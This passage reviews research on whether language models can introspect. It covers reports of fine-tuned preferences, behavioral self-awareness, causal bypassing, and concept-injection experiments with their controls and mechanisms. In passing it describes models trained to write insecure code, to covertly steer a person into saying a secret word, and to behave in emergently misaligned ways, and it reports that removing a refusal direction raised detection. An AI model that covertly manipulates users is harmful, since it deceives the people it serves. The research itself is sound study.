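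The ten pairs shown for each shopper can help investigate this. If a report comes from weighing the flats in the prompt, the reported weight for ceiling height should be less accurate when the two ceilings are nearly equal, because the model then has hardly any ceiling contribution to read. Accuracy should be the same on every pair if the model has stored "Macbeth hates high ceilings" as a fact, or if it simulates choices between flats it makes up. An experimenter could also leave out the flats and just ask for Macbeth's weights.

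Self-simulation therefore remains possible, though it would have to be more elaborate than the kind that predicts a second letter. Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and that training on the choices may simply have disposed them to give the matching report.

### Risky, and willing to admit it

Plunkett's design builds on an earlier experiment in *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which asked models about broad habits instead of precise weights. One habit was taking risks. The models trained on choices such as a 50% chance of a large reward against a smaller guaranteed one, and the training examples always favoured the gamble. The examples never described the gamble as risky or described the model, but when asked afterwards, the models tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

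Models could also report stranger habits to some extent. Some had been trained on examples of insecure computer code. Others had learned to play a game called Make Me Say, in which the model steers a conversation so that the other person says a secret word, such as "ring", without noticing what is going on.

These questions were about the model itself, whereas a question about Macbeth may only draw out what a model has learned about Macbeth. The training text also contained no self-descriptions for the model to recall. It is less clear how training on gambles led the model to describe itself as "risky", but later work on open models has suggested a surprisingly simple explanation.

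Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make risky or safe choices. They used an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the output of a layer while the original parameters stay fixed. The adapter added almost the same direction to the activations every time, whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

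Wang and colleagues also looked at which words that direction made more likely. For a model trained to play safe, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, along with "clarinet". They suggest that the original model already had a general representation of caution or risk, which many of its circuits use. Training on choices would then push the activations towards this representation, affecting both the choices and anything else the model says that draws on the same concept.

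Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this to the other habits, using a different model for each kind of task. They used the smallest possible adapter, called rank-1, on a single layer. If the layer normally turns an input x into Wx, the adapted layer gives

h = Wx + c·(a·x)·b

Here a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and c is a constant. The product a·x is a single number, so the adapter can only push the activations along the direction b, by an amount that depends on the input. The researchers then tried adding a fixed vector in place of the adapter. They extracted one vector from the adapter's effects and trained another directly on the desired behaviour.

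The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier judged to be self-aware, meaning that they correctly described the habit.

| What produced the habit | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Fixed vector extracted from that adapter | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
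| Fixed vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A single direction does nearly as well as the large adapter, and slightly better for insecure code. But each habit has its own direction rather than sharing a general one for self-knowledge. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained the risk and code habits into the same model, the vectors were nearly unrelated. The risk vectors produced only about 20% self-aware answers to questions about code, and the code vectors produced about 10% on questions about risk.

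These results make the self-reports look less impressive. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", to be answered in one word. If a vector makes everything to do with risk more prominent, the model may say "risk" for much the same reason that Lindsey's hypothetical model says "love". A useful control would be to ask the same model whether a cautious accountant prefers risk or safety. If it says "risk" again, its first answer wasn't really a report of its own preference.

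The secret words are harder to explain this way, since some of the questions asked for a dictionary definition or a film title that fits the word. But a push towards the concept of a ring could still lead a model to define "ring", and the models did worst on those questions.

### Two causal graphs

Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that fine-tuning may change an internal state and the report about it separately. They argue that this problem, which they call causal bypassing, could affect all of these experiments, including Plunkett's own.

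```
Grounded report

fine-tuning ──> weighting ──> choices
                    │
                    └───────> report

Bypassed report

fine-tuning ──> weighting ──> choices
     │
     └──────────────────────> report
```

In the first graph, the weight the model gives to ceiling height causes it to report that Macbeth hates high ceilings. In the second, training on Macbeth's choices causes both the model's tendency to choose low ceilings and its report. Either graph is consistent with a correlation of 0.54, or of any other size, between weights and reports.

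If something later changes the weighting, a report that depends on the state itself is more likely to stay accurate than one that draws on stored self-knowledge. Morris and Plunkett point out that stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a correct description for each one.

More fine-tuning can't distinguish between the graphs, because it could change a model's behaviour and its self-description separately. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models trained into harmful behaviour described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back after further training made them behave better. Binder and colleagues' changed-behaviour test uses similar logic. Such results are evidence against a fixed self-description that stays the same however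 the behaviour changes, but they don't show that the change in behaviour caused the change in description.

The experimenter has to intervene on the weighting itself, after training. Suppose the model gives ceiling height a weight of -60. The experimenter finds the activations that carry this weight, changes them so that the model chooses as if the weight were +60, and asks the model to report the weight. If the first graph is correct, the report should move to about +60, and if the second is correct, it should stay at -60. The edit must not affect the report by any other path, but nobody can guarantee that with today's methods. Morris and Plunkett admit that judging whether a bypass is plausible depends partly on intuition.

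It is easier to intervene on a state that has an exact location. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report quantities such as the activation of a single neuron at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, the reports correlated strongly with the real values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running. The reports were no better than chance for late-layer neurons at words well before the question. They beat chance mostly for early-layer neurons at words close to the question, where the correlation reached 0.86.

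The models had apparently learned to infer the neuron's usual activation from other information correlated with it. A neuron's activation depends on the text, so a model that has learned this relationship can report the activation without reading the neuron. Only the intervention revealed this, because the reports had been excellent until then.

Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by including replaced values in the training. Their models had to minimise

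L = w·L_natural + (1 - w)·L_replaced + β·L_drift

The first term penalises errors in reporting natural values, and the second penalises errors in reporting values that the researchers had put in as replacements. The third keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This training greatly improved reports of replaced values and slightly improved reports of natural ones, with the largest benefit on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. But the skill didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. The models also used partly different attention heads to report natural and replaced values, so success with one kind doesn't guarantee that the model reports the other in the same way. Tang and colleagues therefore require good scores on both.

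Nobody can trace Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings to a single neuron, so Atkinson and colleagues looked for signs that the choice and the report rely on the same parts of the network.

They first found that a model can learn a preference without describing it accurately. At checkpoint 1,000, partway through training, the weights behind their 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with those learned weights at only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, the correlation for choices had risen to 0.92 and the correlation for reports to 0.83, without any training on reports. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never reported accurately, and the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their learned weights.

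Between the two checkpoints, the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model already has machinery for putting things into words, and that this machinery can only use a preference stored in an early enough layer. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

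They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new shopper. Both adapters in a pair produced good choices, but only one produced accurate reports. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean the components mattered in the same proportions for both tasks. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

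This is the best evidence in this group of studies for the first graph, and the researchers also used direct interventions across the two tasks to support the comparison. It isn't conclusive, because a similarity of 0.34 leaves a lot of the computation unshared, and a layer can contain both a preference and a separate description of it.

Betley and colleagues said it was unclear whether their models examined themselves when asked, or whether the habit and the description were two effects of the same training. The single-vector findings complicate that choice, because a common cause can lie in the training or in the running model. If training makes two unrelated changes to the parameters, the report doesn't depend on the state behind the choices. If training creates one pattern that is active in every forward pass and drives both the risky choices and the word "risk", the report does depend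 on something internal. It is then grounded as a report about the pattern, but not as a report about the process of choosing. If someone blocked only the pattern's effect on choices, the model would choose safe options and still call itself risk-seeking.

Plunkett's third experiment avoids one version of the objection. Nobody trained the models on Jean Valjean's preferences among cereals, so preference training could not have taught them to describe those preferences. Pretraining could still have taught them this. A model that has read a lot about what poor men in nineteenth-century France could afford may choose the cheap cereal and say that price matters, without either causing the other.

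Morris and Plunkett originally exempted from their criticism experiments in which researchers inject a concept and ask the model whether anything was injected. After a reader suggested how a bypass might occur even in those experiments, they added a note conceding that one could.

### Explaining one's own features

Researchers can also train a model to describe its internal workings instead of its habits and preferences. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. For self-explanation, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged.

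In the main task, the explainer had to describe a feature, a direction in the target's activations that responds to a certain kind of text. The researchers put the direction into the explainer's input in place of a word, asked what it meant, and compared the answer, such as "city names", with an existing description of the feature. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which the explainers hadn't been trained on, and scored each description by how well it predicted the activations on real text.

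The target was Llama-3.1-8B. The second column shows how similar each explainer's activations are to the target's on the same text.

| Explainer | Similarity to target | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

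Self-explanation also needed less data. With under 1% of the training features, Llama reached at least 71% of its final score on every measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores.

Singh and colleagues object that every model has learned to work with its own activations and not with another model's. Llama therefore interprets a Llama direction more easily than one from another model, just as a person can read her own old shorthand more easily than a stranger's, even if she doesn't remember writing it.

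Li and colleagues say that similarity between activations predicts how good the explanations will be, and the table supports this. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target, but its activations are almost the same, and it explained the target as well as the target explained itself. The 70-billion-parameter model is far more capable but did worse on both measures. It also depended heavily on a step that translates the target's activations into its own format. When that step started from random numbers instead of a trained translation, the model's score on whole activations fell from 33.8 to 12.6. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a version of the model trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, while the target scored 43.5 on itself. Li and colleagues still describe the advantage as privileged access.

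The task also leaves out the hardest part of introspection, which is finding the state. The experimenter does that, then extracts the state and gives it to the model as input. A model that can describe a direction it receives this way may be unable to find that state while doing something else.

A different objection applies to Li and colleagues' other two tasks. In one, the explainer predicted how the target's output would change if the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from another sentence. Qwen3-8B exactly predicted its own output 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B exactly predicted Qwen's 54.1% of the time. When the researchers trained Qwen without showing it the replacement activations, it still scored 59.9%, so most of its advantage over Llama can't have come from reading activations in a familiar format.

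The last task used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to say whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Before training, Qwen nearly always said its answer would stay the same. After training, it was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%.

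Here the explainer was given only text, so the shorthand objection doesn't apply. But Qwen can answer the question while ignoring the hint, then check whether that answer differs from its answer with the hint. Llama can do the same, but that gives Llama's answers, not Qwen's. The training therefore produced correct statements of whether a hint mattered, which unprompted explanations often lack, but self-simulation would be enough to produce them.

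## Planting an internal state and asking about it

Nobody can identify the activations that make a model choose flats the way Macbeth would. Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter plants a known activation pattern, such as the one that represents bread, and asks whether the model notices anything.

### From "Tell me about bread" to an injected thought

To get the pattern for bread, Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records one layer's activations just before the reply. He then subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that stands for bread in that layer. While the model processes a different conversation, he adds a multiple of v to the activations h in the same layer:

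h′ = h + α·v

α is the strength of the injection. In a toy layer with three activations, suppose the request about bread gives 2, 0.5 and -1, and the average for other words is 1, 0.5 and 0. Then v is 1, 0 and -1. If the activations in the new conversation are 0.3, 1.1 and 0.4, injecting v with α = 2 changes them to 2.3, 1.1 and -1.6. All the later layers use the changed activations.

In the main experiment, the user tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues until the end of the reply. Another model judges the reply, which counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.

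Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 was the newest model tested, so the 20% figure describes models from 2025.

The model often failed to notice weak injections. Sometimes it denied detecting anything even though the concept appeared in its reply, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With strong injections, the concept could take over the reply completely. When the concept was "dust", for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it were looking at one. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

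The rule about order matters because an injected concept tends to show up in what the model writes, and the model could then notice it there. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer, the model denied detecting a thought, mentioned amphitheaters for no apparent reason, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey doesn't count this as a success because the model inferred the injection from its own output. In a successful reply, the model claims detection before it has written anything that would help an outsider guess that something was wrong, so the claim must have come from something inside the network. Post hoc reconstruction can't explain the successes either, because the most plausible answer is the same whether or not the experimenter has injected something.

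This argument doesn't show that the model noticed anything, though. The injection might simply have pushed it towards saying yes.

### Hands, cows and other models

Lindsey tested whether injection made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes in general by asking it unrelated questions to which it normally says no. Injection didn't increase the number of yes answers. He also considered that a model injected with the concept of bread might claim detection only because doing so let it talk about bread. He therefore tried another version of the prompt, which told the model it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

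Other models may behave differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Victor Godet on Mistral-22B. Injection made the model more likely to answer yes to questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", by about as much as it did for the question about injected thoughts.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the most thorough controls in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. They counted only coherent replies, since strong injections often produced gibberish. The rate of claimed detection varied by layer, reaching 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. Neither model produced a false alarm in control trials without an injection, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama had 50. Zero false alarms in 30 trials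 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

Injection produced few extra yes answers to plain questions with obvious answers, apart from some odd exceptions. Under injection, Qwen answered yes 22.7% of the time when asked if it had a special interest in fruit, and Llama answered yes 11.2% of the time when asked if snakes have eyelids.

Lederman and Mahowald then asked questions that resembled the original more closely. In one, the researcher said he could give the model the feeling of having hands and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. Another used the same format to ask whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At one layer and strength where detection was common, Qwen answered yes to the hands question 29% of the time and to the cow question 16.3% of the time. At every layer where the researchers made the comparison,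 the rates for these questions stayed below the rate for the original question.

What remains after subtracting the 29% isn't necessarily real detection, because a uniform push towards yes could also produce the gap. Suppose that without an injection, the log-odds of a yes are -5 for the question about injected thoughts and -7 for the one about hands. Both probabilities are below 1%, so 30 control trials would probably show no false alarms. If the injection adds 5 to both log-odds, the model will answer yes 50% of the time to the question about injected thoughts and 12% of the time to the one about hands. The starting log-odds may differ simply because it is more plausible that a researcher can inject thoughts into a model than that he can give it hands.

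A measurement with the logit lens counts against the idea that injection pushes the models equally toward yes on every question. The logit lens applies a network's final output step to its middle layers to show which words they already favour. When the models denied detecting an injection, the ratio of yes to no in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without the injection. For the plain questions, injection made yes less likely relative to no. So the effect depends on the question, but the questions about hands and the cow would have been a stricter comparison than the plain ones.

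In the most revealing control, Lederman and Mahowald gave Qwen a transcript of a researcher asking another model about injected thoughts, and asked it whether the researcher had injected anything into that model. While Qwen read, they injected the concept into Qwen itself. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet at many injection layers it said yes as often as when the question was about itself.

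At some earlier layers, the model said yes much more often about itself. The researchers took this gap as evidence of direct access in the first version of their paper. The rival explanation, as Macar and colleagues describe it, was that an injection makes the visible conversation look improbable to the model, which then infers tampering. A model reasoning this way should also suspect tampering in another model's conversation, so inference did not seem to explain the gap.

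But the question about the other model had come in a much longer prompt that included the transcript. When Lederman and Mahowald used similarly long prompts to ask about Qwen itself, detection at the early layers fell to about the level they had found for the other model, so much of the gap had come from prompt length. They also tried a short prompt asking "you, Qwen" about thoughts injected into a separate speaker called Chat. Qwen answered yes about Chat far more often than with the long prompt, though in many cases still significantly less often than about itself. That leaves some support for direct access, but the result depended so much on the wording, and on a speaker role unfamiliar to the model, that they lost confidence in their first interpretation.

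A better test would use a question that the model can't answer with yes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* lists ten tokens, injects a concept at one of them or at none, and asks the model which one it was. It takes the highest-scoring allowed answer at the first output position, before the model has written anything. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the ten positions, including shuffled labels.

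| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time, and a general push towards answering yes wouldn't help a model choose the right position. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the experimenters kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Llama also often reported an injection when there was none. With shuffled digits as labels, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. Still, accuracy stayed below 10% when the experimenters injected random patterns of the same size, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance.

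### The apple problem

Detecting a planted concept is different from identifying it. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%, even at the best layers. When Qwen reported detecting a concept and named a specific wrong one, it named "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%.

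"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word. When asked to name a word with no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%. So Qwen may detect that something is unusual, answer yes, and then complete the answer with its default word. Llama's answers are harder to explain, because it gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01% for the same request.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect injections without detecting their content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which someone notices a real signal that something is odd and then invents an account of what it was. They support their conclusion partly by pointing out that the wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts. But their grading instructions made this almost inevitable, because the judge had to accept any guess close in meaning to the concept, such as "cold" for "snow",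 and mark only clearly unrelated words wrong. If a model had a vague sense of the concept, its near misses would have been marked correct. The low rate of correct answers despite this generous grading is better evidence that the models don't detect the content, as is how often they guessed "apple".

Lindsey's tests on Opus 4.1 point the same way. He reversed the concept vectors, for example subtracting the vector for bread instead of adding it. At a suitable strength, the model detected the reversed vectors about as readily as the ordinary ones, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100.

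Lederman and Mahowald tested where the correct names come from by stopping the injection at the end of the user's question, before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at about the middle layers or later. With the injection left on, wrong guesses such as "apple" typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to guess "apple" unless the injection continues long enough to make it produce the right word.

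The two parts of a correct reply may therefore have different sources. When Qwen says that it detects a thought about bread, "I detect a thought" may depend on an internal signal, while "bread" comes from the same kind of push that makes Lindsey's hypothetical model say "love". Lindsey finds the naming unsurprising, since a model under injection tends to talk about the concept anyway, but he thinks the detection needs explaining.

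### Told to be obsessed

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect something, but doubt that they are detecting their own internal states. A model might detect only that something about a conversation is irregular, which it would do as easily with a strange prompt as with a strange activation.

They therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but put instructions such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. When the models could only report an injected thought or no injected thought, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B behaved much as Claude had, detecting a fair share of the injections with few false alarms. But the models also reported injected thoughts on some of the trials where only the prompt had changed.

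The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. None of the three models they report on could reliably tell an injected thought from manipulated text. Llama scored near chance and favoured the answer "injected thought", while Gemma mostly said that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B hardly detected anything, with or without the third answer.

This is a problem for anyone who takes the two-answer test as proof of introspection. If a model has read an order to be obsessed with bread and must say either that someone put a thought in its mind or that nothing happened, it may reasonably choose the first answer.

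The three-answer result is less informative than it looks. A model can identify the trials with manipulated text just by reading the prompt, so failing to do so suggests that it misunderstood the options or preferred one answer too strongly. Llama had recognised ordinary trials in the simpler test but was near chance with three answers, so the new question may have disrupted an ability it already had. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a model could look for suspicious instructions in the text and, if it found none, call any remaining oddity an injection.

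A control from Lederman and Mahowald suggests that not every oddity in a conversation is enough to make a model claim to detect a thought. In their standard prompt, the model acknowledges the researcher's explanation with "Ok." In one version, they prefilled a random concept instead, so the model appeared to reply "Bread." This strange reply was visible in the conversation, but neither model ever claimed to detect a thought when nothing was injected. When the same concept was also injected, the visible word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. At one layer, it raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1% to 23.8%.

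Lindsey also tested whether Claude could keep an injected concept separate from the text it was reading. He injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence. In one run he asked what word it was thinking about, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence. To pass, the model had to give a word that a judge could match to the injected concept among nine random words, and reproduce the sentence exactly. Every model he tested did well above chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best. So an injected concept can influence a model's answer without getting mixed into its report of what it read.

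However, the model never had to compare the two in a single answer. Lindsey suggests that the model simply uses different attention heads for the two requests, as models must in all sorts of tasks. The question about the word also has the "love" problem, since the model may just say whatever the injection has made likely. The Opus models also did substantially worse when he removed the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt.

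### Ending the injection before the question

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so self-simulation could explain its report. Suppose the injected concept is bread. Without looking back at any earlier state, the model could silently work out what it would say next, and "bread" would come up because the injection affects that computation too. Since bread has nothing to do with the conversation, the model would say that it detects a thought. The report would be correct, but it would describe a state the model had just produced under the same injection, rather than the original state.

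If the injection ends before the question arrives, the model finds nothing unusual when it works out an answer from the clean text of the question. A correct report must then depend on something the injection left in the cache. The experiments differ considerably in whether the injection ends before the question.

| Experiment | Tokens with the injection | Active during the question? | Active during the answer? |
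|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, main experiment | From just before the question to the end of the reply | Yes | Yes |
| Lederman and Mahowald, shortened version | From just before the question to the end of the user's turn | Yes | No |
| Singh and colleagues | The question | Yes | Only for Gemma |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The first exchange | No | No |
| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | One of ten listed tokens | No | No |

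Pearson-Vogel and colleagues fixed the text of the first exchange in advance, so the injection couldn't change what the model appeared to have said. They measured how likely Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was to answer yes in the second exchange. With a plain explanation of the experiment, an injection raised that probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document about how information passes through the cache and about earlier work on introspection, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

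Even with the plain prompt, which seemed to fail completely, the logit lens showed a strong signal for "yes" that appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked around layer 60, and faded in the last few layers. A model can therefore carry information about an injection even when that information hardly affects its answer.

The researchers also had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine. If all nine are equally likely, learning which one was injected gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of information. With the best prompt, the model's choices gave 1.66 bits, about as much as narrowing nine concepts down to three. The model nearly always identified programming and identified death 89% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread.

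That seems to conflict with the idea of detection without content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can survive in the cache and make the model more likely to give that concept's number on the list, without the model recognising the injection. Both findings could be true, because the content remains after the injection ends but the process that answers yes or no may not use it.

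Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls give another reason for caution. Injection barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions the model was confused about, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the shift in answers about injection. The direction also varied, and with a poetic document in the prompt, injection made the model less likely to answer yes. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. If the models' answers depended on a clear signal that something had happened, a helpful explanation shouldn't reverse them.

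Ending the injection early doesn't rule out a rerun from the altered cache, and neither does Lindsey's "bread" experiment. The model could be reporting a new trace of the concept that forms as it reads the question. An experimenter could test this by measuring how strongly the concept is present in the activations while the model reads the question, then removing it from them. If the model still detected the injection, it would probably be using the older trace directly.

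The test with ten positions makes self-simulation even less likely. Simulating its next words might give the model the word "bread", but not the position it has to report. To find the position this way, it would have to reprocess each of the ten tokens from clean text and compare the results with the cache before producing its first output token. Reading a trace of the change from the right position seems much simpler.

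### Features that say no by default

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that respond to an injection. They first tested whether concept vectors trigger detection by pointing in a single direction that makes the model say yes. Such a direction does seem to contribute. When they weakened the easily detected concepts' push along the main direction to the level typical of other concepts, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. But a single direction can't be the whole explanation, because reversing an injection would then reverse its effect. When they injected the difference between two easily detected concepts both ways, A minus B and B minus A, both versions triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

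They then divided the network's computation into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done to study how Claude adds. They found 200 features that push Gemma towards answering "No", which they call gates. Many of them are most active when nothing unusual has happened, and an injection makes them less active. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they ran Gemma without an injection but set the gates to the activity they have during one, Gemma claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

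Hundreds of thousands of earlier features seem to act on the gates, each contributing a little evidence. Some respond to terms related to a particular concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and informal changes of direction. Switching off these features while a concept was present roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

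Two results support the split between detecting an injected concept and naming it. When the researchers began Gemma's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish, resetting the gates lowered the rate of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than for detection. Detection also worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the later layers.

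The mechanism appears to develop during later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as with one. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The ability was still absent after further training on example replies, and first appeared after a stage in which the model learned from pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. Since nobody trained these models on injections, the ability must be a by-product of training for other purposes.

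Gemma's ability to detect a planted state may also be stronger than its ordinary answers suggest. When the researchers removed a direction involved in refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training one extra vector to be added to every forward pass raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. Because that vector was trained on examples of correct reports, its success is weaker evidence of what the model would do unaided. But the researchers found that the same layers still mattered, and they think the vector mostly strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

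*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* objects that such features come from a separately trained approximation of the network, which may not compute exactly as the model does. It studies attention heads in the original network instead. In each of its three models, it finds a group of 32 "gate heads" that affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two later "router heads" that help choose which position.

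When the experimenters redirected the router heads' attention to another token, the model's most common answer became that token's position, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. When they restored the gate heads to their undisturbed outputs, the models reported positions less often, even when the router heads still carried information about the injection's location. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, had found no single attention head that mattered much for detection. The tasks may explain the difference, since finding a position requires the network to attend to particular earlier tokens, but the second study also searched for groups of heads that work together.

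These circuits provide some of the evidence about mechanisms that Singh and colleagues ask for. They show that researchers can suppress a model's report of an injection while leaving much of its information about the injection intact. They don't show that detection is second-order, which would require the circuit to represent what another computation is doing. Gates that become less active when activations are unusual could be doing something closer to detecting a misspelt word than to monitoring another computation. Singh and colleagues make this point about the circuit in Gemma. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim second-order monitoring either, and their results give little reason to. Their model did about as well when they falsely told it that they had retrained its parameters, so it apparently couldn't identify what kind of change had occurred.

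*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* treats anomaly detection and introspection as compatible. It counts noticing an internal change as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so a fairly simple anomaly detector could qualify. The study also replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept word, without injecting anything. The models rarely reported its position, so they were responding to something other than the word's meaning. But an ordinary word in a list of tokens isn't much of an anomaly, so the control doesn't show how the models would respond to text that really was out of place.

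Singh and colleagues and Macar and colleagues both used Gemma 3 27B, so an experimenter could run the obsessive prompts from the first study and measure how the circuit found in the second responds. If telling the model to be obsessed with bread suppresses the same gates as injecting the concept of bread, the gates probably respond to oddity in general. If strange prompts leave the gates active and only an injection suppresses them, they are responding to something in the model's internal state that the text doesn't produce.
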